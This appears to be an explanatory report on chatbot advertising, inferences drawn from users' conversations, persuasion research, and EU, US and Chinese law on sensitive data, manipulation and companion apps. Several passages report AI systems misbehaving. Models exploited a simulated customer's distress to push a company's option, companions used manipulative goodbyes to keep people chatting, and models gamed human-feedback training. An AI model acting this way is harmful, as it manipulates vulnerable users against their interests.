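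The test showed that an outsider can easily place an advertisement by describing a kind of conversation. It used nobody's personal data, as Cox (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, so it didn't show that targeting by phone number or email works. Cox's account of that targeting relies on the options OpenAI offers advertisers and on the company's replies, which match OpenAI's own instructions.

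Researchers need to compare users to find out who sees the advertisements. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), a site called ChatGPT Ad Library had recorded at least 43,410 advertisements by mid-October, but the site collects them by sending ChatGPT its own shopping questions.

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026 by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, compared the advertisements shown to different users. It used a "sock puppet audit", in which researchers set up accounts for invented people and record what a service shows them. The team created 91 such accounts, as Communicate Online reports in *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Accounts representing people with lower incomes were more likely to see advertisements, and most of the advertisements were for consumer goods. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026)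 later wrote an article for the Brookings Institution about who sees the advertisements, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*.

This result doesn't establish that OpenAI infers income and sells access to poorer people. Advertisers might bid more for the kinds of questions those accounts asked, or the system might rate more products as relevant to them. The test also used only 91 invented people, so it can't show how large the difference is among a billion real users. But the finding adds to a difference that OpenAI's prices already create, because people who can afford Plus or Pro see no advertisements.

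### Meta's and Google's approaches

Meta can use conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements across its services, except conversations about sensitive topics such as health, politics and religion. Axios reports that Meta can also use some conversations held through its smart glasses. If Alice asks Meta AI about quick dinners, a related advertisement could appear on Instagram days later, when she has no reason to connect the two. Meta has also started offering an incognito mode in which its servers use a question only to answer it and store nothing.

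Google has so far been more cautious about advertising in its assistant than in its search engine. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Google had no current plans to put advertisements in the Gemini app. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no official documentation of paid advertising there as of May, although Google was already placing advertisements around and, in some markets, inside the AI-written summaries in its search results. This difference may not last, because by August Axios listed Google among the companies exploring advertising on their chatbots.

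OpenAI also excludes sensitive topics, but it limits where advertisements appear, while Meta limits which conversations it uses to choose them. OpenAI does not place advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Some health and finance companies can still advertise elsewhere in ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August.

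The difference matters if Alice tells ChatGPT about her fever on Monday and asks for recipes on Thursday. OpenAI's rule keeps advertisements away from Monday's conversation. But ChatGPT may have saved the fever as a memory, and OpenAI's help page does not explain whether the fever can influence Thursday's advertisement. Meta's rule should prevent such influence on Meta's own advertisements, provided that its software classifies the first conversation as one about health.

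### A user who never mentions illness

Now suppose Alice never mentions her health to any assistant. Over two months, she asks for easy meals, ways to get through an afternoon at work when she is worn out, and help wording her third request for a Friday off. A topic filter might reasonably classify these as cooking, productivity and office correspondence. A stricter filter might count the question about feeling worn out as health, but it still wouldn't count the other two.

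If these cues are as strong as the three weak cues in the earlier example, they raise the probability that Alice is chronically ill from 10% to 57%. Each conversation passes the filter because the cues point to illness only in combination.

The advertising system doesn't have to calculate that probability or store a label such as "ill". It may learn only that people who ask this mixture of questions often buy supplements. Alice would then see the same advertisement she would have seen if the system had diagnosed her, but an engineer searching the company's records for health data would find nothing.

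The table compares a ban on sensitive topics with a ban on using health traits to choose advertisements, whether the user stated those traits or the system inferred them.

| Why Alice sees a supplement advertisement | Ban on sensitive topics | Ban on using health traits |
|---|---|---|
| She has just described her symptoms | Stops it | Stops it |
| She has asked which supplements vegetarians need | Depends on whether the filter counts this as health | Allows it |
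| She is asking about suitcases, but her profile marks her as probably ill | Allows it | Stops it |
| She is asking about suitcases, but her past questions resemble those of people who buy supplements | Allows it | Stops it only if the ban covers patterns that stand in for illness |
| The seller uploaded her address from a list of patients | Allows it | Stops it only if the ban covers advertisers' data |

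A ban on inferred traits therefore has to cover the system's results as well as its labels. An outside tester could create pairs of accounts that were identical except that one had asked Alice's three questions, then ask about suitcases from each. If the system consistently showed more health products to the accounts with Alice's history, it would be acting on the pattern, whatever its engineers called it.

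Such a ban would also have drawbacks. Some people with a chronic illness would welcome an advertisement for easy meals or a better chair, and advertising helps pay for a free service. Banning the use of every pattern that correlates with illness could rule out almost all personalisation, since age, shopping habits and working hours all correlate with health. Topic exclusions are crude, but a company can apply them with an ordinary classifier, and they protect people who state their condition outright.

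### Whether personal information makes AI more persuasive

The advertising system decides which message Alice sees. A chatbot could also use what it knows about her to write the message, and several experiments have tested how much more persuasive that makes it.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known positive result. In this experiment, 900 people held short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's details, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%, which the researchers describe as how often GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent when the two were not equally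 persuasive.

That comparison combines the effect of the personal details with any advantage GPT-4 has over an ordinary debater. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%.

Studies that compared AI messages with one another found much less benefit from tailoring. *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments in which a language model argued against participants' political views. The arguments changed people's attitudes, but those tailored to a person's traits and beliefs did little better than a single generic message.

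The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Giving a model information about the person increased its persuasive effect by less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

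Background information about a person therefore seems to add little to political persuasion. One likely reason is that people explain their objections during a conversation, so a model that starts with no information about them can still respond to what matters to them. A small average effect could still matter in a close election or a very large campaign, since half a percentage point of ten million people is 50,000.

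These experiments are a poor guide to advertising because they gave people arguments on assigned issues. An advertiser gains mostly by choosing whom to target. A dull advertisement for supplements may sell well to people who are always tired, even if its wording isn't tailored to them.

People may also not notice that a chatbot is selling something. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites *Ads That Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 179 people in which a chatbot inserted personalised product advertisements into its answers. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones. OpenAI's separation of advertisements from answers is therefore a valuable protection, but users would have difficulty checking it themselves.

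### Known traits and moments of weakness

If a shop infers that Alice is careful with money and tells her its kettle is the cheapest, it is using a trait to persuade her. She may dislike the inference, but she can compare prices and decide. Suppose instead that her rent is due in the morning and she asks at midnight how to get $300. A lender's offer may succeed then because she is frightened and has no time to compare. The lender doesn't need to know her age, politics or personality, and the same offer might fail a week later.

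The persuasion experiments varied what the model knew about people but not whether it reached them at a bad moment, so their small effects provide little evidence about this kind of exploitation. The closest evidence comes from other research. De Freitas and colleagues kept strangers in a chat with a message that used no personal information except that they were leaving. Jiang and colleagues found that 12 of 15 models used a simulated customer's distress or lack of money to push a company's preferred option, although the study did not measure whether real customers would give in. A direct test would make the same offer at random times, including when people were desperate, but this would be hard to justify ethically.

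Privacy settings offer little protection at such moments. When Alice turns off personalisation, ChatGPT stops using her past chats to choose advertisements but still uses the current one, where she has just written about the rent. OpenAI excludes mental-health conversations, which covers some of the worst cases, but a filter might classify a question about $300 as personal finance rather than mental health. Buchodi found credit and lending companies among ChatGPT's advertisers.

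OpenAI's advertising auction could favour moments of financial desperation without anyone intending it. OpenAI lets advertisers optimise for purchases or other results, and it considers expected outcomes when it selects advertisements. If people accept expensive loans three times as often on the night before rent is due, a system that predicts results accurately will rate a loan advertisement more highly that night. To prevent this, OpenAI could refuse all loan advertisements, or it could train the system to detect financial desperation and withhold loan advertisements when it does. The second option would still let people compare loans in calmer moments, but OpenAI would have to infer who is desperate, which is the inference a predatory lender would find most useful.

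## What the law says about inferred traits and exploited vulnerability

European law regulates inferring that someone is vulnerable separately from exploiting that vulnerability. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts inferences about sensitive traits, regardless of what a company does with them. The EU's AI Act bans some ways of exploiting people's weaknesses, however the company learned about them. Both laws give limited protection to someone like Alice, who has unpaid rent. The GDPR doesn't count financial trouble among the traits that get extra protection, and exploiting it with AI breaks the AI Act only under several conditions, including significant harm.

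### When an inference counts as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing special-category data unless an exception applies. This includes data that reveals a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Processing" covers almost anything a company can do with data, including storing it.

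In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided whether this prohibition covers traits that nobody has stated. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself.

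The CJEU has held that data which can indirectly reveal a sensitive trait get the same protection under Article 9 of the GDPR as data which state it. The wording had left this unclear, because Article 9 refers to data "revealing" politics or religion but "concerning" health or sex life, and "concerning" could suggest a more direct link. On that reading, an inference about Alice's religion would get extra protection and an inference about her health would not. The court rejected the distinction, partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal".

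Assistants usually infer traits from weaker cues than a partner's name, and two later judgments help with such cases. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that it doesn't matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated orders for non-prescription pharmacy medicines as health data, even though some customers would have been buying for someone else. A mistaken record that Alice is chronically ill would therefore also be health data.

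None of these judgments sets a minimum probability. In the earlier example, one cue raised the chance that Alice was ill to 25%, and three raised it to 57%. If any cue that might reveal a trait were enough, almost every chat history would be special-category data because of its hints about religion or health. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, a law firm's analysis, warned that the 2022 ruling could have significant practical implications for this reason. But if only a finished inference counted, a company could keep all the cues without an Article 9 exception until it combined them.

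### Consent, access and erasure

The exception most relevant to assistants is explicit consent, which Faegre Drinker (2022) lists in its account of the Lithuanian case. The person must agree to one or more specified purposes. Alice's request for a sick-leave email isn't explicit agreement to let the company store a guess about chronic illness. Meaningful agreement is hard to get when neither side knows in advance what the assistant will infer.

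If a company holds an inference about Alice, she can ask for a copy under Article 15. The CJEU confirmed in *Nowak* (2017) that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. Her separate right to move data to another service covers only data she provided, so it lets her take her messages to a competitor but not the profile built from them.

Article 17 lets her demand that the company erase her data in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or has no other legal ground for keeping them after she withdraws consent. This right covers inferences as well as messages, although a company may struggle to find and remove everything it derived from one remark.

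### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, came close to reversing the 2022 ruling. A draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws, leaked in November 2025. According to PYMNTS, the draft limited extra protection to data that "directly reveals" a trait and excluded anything learned through "comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction".

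The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) illustrated the effect with a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones. The company notices that one employee often visits a health clinic at lunchtime and infers a health condition. Under the leaked draft, the inference would have lost its special protection, and the employer could have kept it on file for promotion decisions.

The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal on 19 November 2025 (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*). Anu Talus, who chairs the umbrella group of European data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

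The published version instead added an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. Under the text quoted by the CED (2026), which represents European dentists, companies would have to take measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing special-category data. If they found some anyway, they would have to remove it or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the system's outputs. The exception is meant for companies that don't aim to process such data but end up with residual amounts, according to a note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments.

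An assistant designed to infer its users' health would not qualify. Memory is a harder case. Dash and colleagues found that more than half of the people with saved memories had special-category data in them, although OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving such details unprompted. A company could call those entries residual, but a regulator could reply that if a product saves such data about half of its users, doing so is part of how it works.

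The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. They would also add an Article 88 bis that would let a company process personal data to develop or run AI on the basis of its "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies already rely on this ground for training, but that the legality of doing so has been disputed.

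noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from an Austrian privacy campaign group, calls the article a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that AI companies' profits would typically outweigh people's rights, and that the safeguards in the article, such as the right to object, already apply without it.

For sensitive traits, noyb's criticism is probably too broad, because a company that relies on legitimate interest under Article 6 of the GDPR still needs an exception to Article 9. But loneliness, attachment to a chatbot and money trouble usually fall outside Article 9, so Article 88 bis could become the main rule for inferences about them.

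The Commission also wants to let companies resist access requests they consider abusive, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. This could affect research as well as individuals. Dash and colleagues relied on histories that users had exported, and a company might argue that users who request their histories for research aren't doing so to protect their own data.

None of this is law yet. Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament adopts a position, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to do so in February 2027. As of December 2026, the court's 2022 reading of Article 9 still applies.

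### Inferences in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, predispositions, attitudes and other characteristics. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose these inferences to consumers who ask for them, even if it drew them from public records. It doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as the algorithm it used. A 2024 amendment added that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it.

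Californians have less control over whether a business makes the inference. A business generally doesn't need consent to infer that Alice is ill. Her right to deletion covers information the business collected from her, which arguably excludes conclusions it drew itself. She can tell a business to limit its use of her sensitive information, but only if the business handles that information to infer characteristics about her.

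That last rule depends on why a company processes the data, which the CJEU treated as irrelevant in the Meta case. In California, the right to limit would not cover an assistant that reads about Alice's fever only to write her email, but it would cover one that uses the fever to build a profile. This separates helping from profiling more clearly than European law does, but Alice must rely on the company's account of why it processed her message.

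### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argued that European law gives people too little control over what companies conclude about them compared with the data they hand over. They proposed a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify three things:

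1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision
3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. An employer screening job applicants for depression from their chat histories would probably fail all three tests. The classifier that Sehgal and colleagues tested on ChatGPT histories was wrong about roughly two-thirds of the people it flagged, so it would fail the third test even if screening were an acceptable purpose.

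Companies can object that a full justification would expose trade secrets and be expensive. People would also disagree about who should decide what is "acceptable", which is a moral judgement. The accuracy test could hurt users by encouraging companies to collect more data about them, since more data often makes an inference more reliable.

The proposal is harder to apply to assistants than to credit scoring, where a company decides in advance what to predict. A language model may adjust its answer to Alice's likely health or job without producing a separate conclusion that anyone could review beforehand. The proposal therefore fits written memories and advertising profiles much better than a model's internal activity. It also focuses on important decisions, so it could miss an inference that only changes which supplement advertisement Alice sees, even if the company makes the same inference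 about millions of people.

### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI, and two of its bans concern manipulation and exploitation. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interprets them in detail, but the guidelines don't bind courts.

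| Element | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts it, with no separate test of informed decision-making |
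| Intent | Not required | Not required |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

For a ban to apply, a system must also be on the market or in use, and it must meet every condition. There must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the person's changed behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe.

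The guidelines mention that a system may learn to manipulate people because its training data contain manipulation, or because it can "game" training on human feedback. Williams and colleagues observed the second in their experiments. A company that released such a model could break the law without intending the manipulation. But the guidelines exempt incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures where significant harm is reasonably likely.

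Authorities normally assess how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. The guidelines let them look at specific people instead when the manipulation is highly personalised or harms particular vulnerable groups. This exception matters because a model that harms 2% of its users may not harm the average user. A provider therefore can't rely entirely on good average results.

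The Act doesn't define significant harm, but the guidelines list factors to weigh: the harm's severity, context, cumulative effects, scale and intensity, how vulnerable the affected people are, and how long the harm lasts or whether it can be reversed. Physical, psychological and financial harm all count, though bruises or temporary discomfort generally don't.

By this standard, most of the individual tactics that De Freitas and colleagues studied would be lawful under Article 5. The most effective reply to a goodbye kept strangers talking for about 80 seconds longer, and nobody suffers significant harm from that. The assessment changes if a companion app uses that reply on the same person every night and she loses sleep for months. Under the guidelines, psychological harm can build up, and short-term effects can become significant when they recur often. An authority would still need evidence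 about that user or people like her, and experiments with strangers can't provide it.

### Whether loneliness or dependence fits

The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers only the three listed grounds, and the guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can be lonely. Under the guidelines, a "specific" social or economic situation means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty or a religious minority. The guidelines add that exploiting loneliness may still fall under the ban on manipulation.

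That ban seems a better fit for dependence. One of the guidelines' examples of psychological harm is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may cause harm such as suicidal behaviour. The guidelines also give a chatbot that exploits "emotional dependency" in advertisements as an example of a system with a manipulative objective. The authority does not have to wait for the harm to occur, which helps because dependence can take months to do damage.

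But dependence alone isn't enough. Suppose Alice talks to a companion every evening, misses it when the service is down, and sees her friends less. The authority would have to show that the app used a banned technique, that the technique impaired her decisions, and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. If she had become isolated because of her illness, the company could argue that the cause lay outside the product. According to the guidelines, a provider may be unable to foresee that someone will become depressed because of events in their personal life.

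Other users would have an easier case under the second ban. Anyone under 18 qualifies by age, and the guidelines describe children as particularly prone to forming attachments to AI. A lonely adult with severe long-term depression might qualify by disability, which includes long-term mental impairments. Article 5(1)(b) could therefore protect one adult but not another who receives the same pleading message, because only the first has a lasting condition.

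The guidelines are also relevant to the loan a lender offered Alice at midnight. They give the example of an algorithm that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can also count as vulnerabilities. Being $300 short before payday probably doesn't, unless it is part of a longer problem. The ban doesn't cover advertisers that target people by broad signals such as their phone model, even if those signals reflect income.

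The guidelines treat unintended bias against poorer people as different from exploitation, but a provider counts as exploiting them if it knows of unlawful discrimination and likely significant harm and doesn't correct it. Failing to check who its advertisements harm doesn't fully protect a provider, because authorities also consider what it could reasonably have foreseen.

### Emotions inferred from text

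A third ban, in Article 5(1)(f), prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It largely doesn't cover emotions inferred from text in chatbot conversations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". According to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), the Commission's guidelines count a person's keystrokes, but not written text, as biometric data.

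Suppose Alice's employer gives its staff an assistant and wants to know who is close to burning out. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits the employer from inferring her distress from her voice or typing rhythm. Under the guidelines, it doesn't prohibit inferring the same distress from the words she types, which may be much more informative. A court could read the ban more widely, because Article 5(1)(f) refers to systems that infer emotions and doesn't contain the word "biometric". Until a court does so, the ban doesn't cover text in practice.

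The employer would still have to comply with the GDPR. If it concluded that Alice was depressed, that conclusion would be data concerning health. A note that she sounded fed up on Tuesday probably wouldn't be, although a year of such notes might indirectly reveal a mental-health condition.

Outside work and education, companies may use biometric emotion recognition, but the AI Act classes it as high-risk. Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* describes how the detailed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were postponed to 2 December 2027. Cornelißen reports that the amendments have been in force since July 2026. A companion app that detects sadness in a user's voice therefore has another year before those duties apply, and detecting it in text will not trigger them.

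### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that cover human-like AI services more broadly. The table shows the draft's terms, which may change in the final rules.

| | New York | California SB 243 | China's draft |
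|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting distress | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal or self-harm expressions and refer the user to crisis services | Keep a protocol against suicidal and self-harm content, with a crisis referral when a user expresses such thoughts | Assess users' emotions; a human takes over when a user says they will attempt suicide |
| Dependence | No specific duty | No specific duty | Assess how dependent users are, and intervene in cases of addiction |
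| Engagement | Remind all users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human | Remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours | Don't make addiction or replacing social contact a design goal; prompt a break after two hours; let users leave easily |
| Minors | No separate rules | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; take measures against sexual content | Identify likely minors, switch them to a special mode, and get a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |

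New York defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asks unprompted emotional questions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. This definition treats memory as part of what creates the relationship. Replika plainly fits it, while a general assistant with memory might fit only in some conversations. California's definition instead covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, and excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

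The two American laws focus on suicide and on users mistaking a machine for a person. Neither directly stops a company from training a companion to keep people talking. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT for only a few minutes a day on average, so a reminder every three hours would have done little for them.

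China's draft addresses the manipulative goodbyes most directly. A provider of emotional companionship may not obstruct users who want to leave, and must promptly end the session when they ask, including by keyword. A character that answers "goodbye" by grabbing the user's arm would break this rule, and no one would have to prove significant harm. But if a user says they will attempt suicide, a human must take over the conversation and the provider must contact a guardian or emergency contact.

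The laws also differ in who can enforce them. In California, an injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day.

### When one law requires what another restricts

An inference that a user is suicidal is health data under the GDPR, so a company needs an Article 9 exception to make it in Europe. New York requires operators of AI companions to look for signs that a user is suicidal. An operator that serves both places could ask European users for explicit consent when they sign up, but a user who refuses may later need help. The GDPR also has an exception for protecting someone's life, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which may not be true of a suicidal user who is typing coherently.

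China's draft would widen the conflict because it requires providers to assess emotions and dependence among their users generally. Under European law, the results could count as health data about many people who are in no danger. The draft also requires providers to protect privacy, but they would still need to read everyone's conversations closely.

There is some tension within EU law too. A company that offers AI companions and wants to avoid the ban on manipulation should take measures against harmful dependence, and it may need to detect dependence to know whether those measures work. Yet the European Commission stresses that complying with the AI Act doesn't excuse a breach of data protection law.

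Age causes a similar problem. Most of SB 243's protections for children apply when an operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to find out users' ages. China's draft removes that incentive by requiring providers to identify likely minors, but to do this they must examine adults too.

Lawmakers could resolve these conflicts by permitting such inferences for narrow purposes. The amended AI Act offers a precedent in a new article, described by Loyens & Loeff, that lets companies process sensitive data to find and reduce bias. A similar rule for distress could let a company recognise and respond to a crisis but forbid it to use the inference for advertising or to increase engagement. National governments already have some room to do this, because Article 9 of the GDPR allows exceptions for substantial public interests if a law provides suitable safeguards.

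### Enforcement so far

The best-known penalty against an AI companion company rested on ordinary data protection rules. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The authority found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for its processing, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no effective way to keep children out. It did not have to decide whether Replika exploited lonely people, or which inferences the app could keep in its memory.

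In January 2025, advocacy groups including the Young People's Alliance filed a complaint about Replika with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They alleged that the company marketed the app deceptively and designed it to encourage emotional dependence. Such a complaint is a request for an investigation and does not prove the allegations.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots, how they use what people tell the chatbots, and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The agency used a power meant for studying an industry, so it didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. But it can use the orders to compel companies to hand over internal records, which could show whether a company measured its product's effect on emotionally attached users before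 releasing it.

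## Telling users what has been inferred and asking for consent

The FTC can order a company to explain what it does with people's conversations, but Alice mostly has to rely on what the company chooses to tell her. The company may ask for her consent only once, when she opens an account or turns on memory.

Consent normally assumes that a person knows what she is agreeing to and is free to refuse. When Alice turns on memory, not even the company knows what the assistant will conclude from messages she hasn't written yet, and she can't easily predict it from her own words. If she depends on the assistant, she may also find it hard to refuse its requests. And she can't consent on behalf of her manager, whom she sometimes complains about.

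### How well people predict what a model can infer

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can foresee such inferences. They showed 240 American adults four short synthetic comments each. Every comment let a language model infer one of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute.

On average, participants rated the correct attribute as likely or very likely 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random choices. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Because people could do well on this measure by calling everything likely, the researchers also calculated a score that gave equal weight to spotting the correct attribute and ruling out the other seven. The average was 0.58, and someone who answered "unlikely" every time would have scored 0.50. The researchers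 found no link between people's scores and how often they used chatbots.

Participants also struggled to hide an attribute after the researchers told them what it was. Only 28% of their rewritten comments prevented the inference, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. The writer of one comment said they got more respect for driving people around, and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant reworded this as giving people rides, which left the clue in place.

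The participants might have done better with their own messages than with a stranger's. But they knew the study was about privacy and that there was something to find, and they had to consider only one short comment at a time. An assistant can combine hundreds of messages, so Alice's task is probably harder than theirs.

Software could warn Alice when a message is likely to produce a sensitive memory. Dash and colleagues designed a tool that flags such messages and suggests a different wording, based on their imitation of how ChatGPT writes memories. They report that more than 94% of the reworded messages kept the sensitive detail from being attributed to the user, although the imitation only partly matched ChatGPT's real memories. Rewording also can't help with every message, because Alice can't get advice about a fever without mentioning it.

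### How 18 people reacted to inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues' tool shows people the inferences after a model has made them. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their histories, and the tool analysed up to 100 of each person's recent conversations, using at most four messages from each. It extracted facts and then drew inferences from them, as in the sick-leave example. It linked each fact to the message it came from, so participants could trace any inference to its source.

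The tool produced an average of 411 inferences per person from 208 messages, or about two per message. Participants chose six that stood out, and the tool added the most sensitive remaining inference in each of six categories, such as relationships and goals. Nearly every participant rated 12 inferences, for a total of 215.

Participants felt more interested than upset, with average ratings of 4.33 and 1.67 on five-point scales. Their comfort with an inference averaged 3.97 on the same kind of scale, and one said the tool was almost like a journal. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

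Some of the discomfort came from mistakes. Participants rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, a participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request. Another 15 inferences were accurate but uncomfortable, including one about legal records that touched on a participant's gender identity.

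People were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. The 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74 for comfort, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. One woman didn't dispute the tool's inference that she might be socially isolated, but she hadn't expected her earlier conversations to reveal it. Participants also objected when a system used their words for something they hadn't intended, such as when it inferred an interest in acting from brainstorming for a class.

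People's comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. The table gives average ratings out of 5 for all inferences and for the categories people were least and most willing to share.

| User and purpose | All inferences | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve later conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to show relevant advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
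| Other tools and services, to personalise actions for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

People were more comfortable with the AI company using an inference if they thought it would be useful for the system to know. Usefulness made almost no difference to their comfort with advertisers using it. But each question paired a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers having the inference or to its use for advertising.

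A study of this size can reveal kinds of discomfort that a designer might not have thought of, and the reasons for them, but not how common they are. Even if the 18 participants had been a random sample, 14 out of 18 would be consistent with about 55% to 91% of users. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI, and 15 of them used it daily. All had agreed to upload their chats to a research tool, which people who dread such inferences would be less likely to do.

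The gap between ratings for the AI company and for outsiders is stronger evidence, because the same people rated all three uses of the same inferences. But everyone in the study already used ChatGPT regularly, so it left out people who had avoided it out of distrust. The study also didn't specifically recruit people who were depressed or dependent on a chatbot, for whom consent is most difficult.

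### Consent when an inference is made, kept and passed on

Suppose that over a month Alice tells her assistant that she sleeps badly, has stopped seeing friends and can't face work. The model could infer that she may be having a depressive episode. Monteiro and colleagues recommend separate controls for making an inference, keeping it and passing it on. In this case, the requests might look like this:

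| Stage | Request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Making the inference | To every user during set-up: "May we check your messages for signs of depression, so that the assistant can respond more carefully?" | Alice doesn't yet know what the check will find |
| Keeping it | "You've mentioned poor sleep and not seeing friends. Keep this for later chats until 31 January?" | Someone else may see the request |
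| Passing it on | "To book this appointment, we would tell the clinic: 'Low mood and poor sleep for a month.' Send, edit or leave out?" | A recorded refusal could reveal the inference |

The company has to ask everyone the set-up question. If the assistant asked only people whose messages suggested depression, the question would reveal the inference, and the assistant would be asking permission for something the system had already done. Asking everyone avoids this, but Alice learns less from a general question about what she is accepting. It is therefore hard to get consent that is specific to an inference before the inference is made.

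Refusing this check can stop the company from running a separate depression classifier on her messages, but a model can still pick up on her mood as it writes a reply. If she later writes that she wants to die, the assistant should respond to that even though she refused the check.

The request to keep the information mentions only what Alice said, so she doesn't have to read a diagnosis. But the request is honest only if the system stores only those remarks. If the system will store "possible depressive episode", she needs to see those words before she agrees, and they might hurt her.

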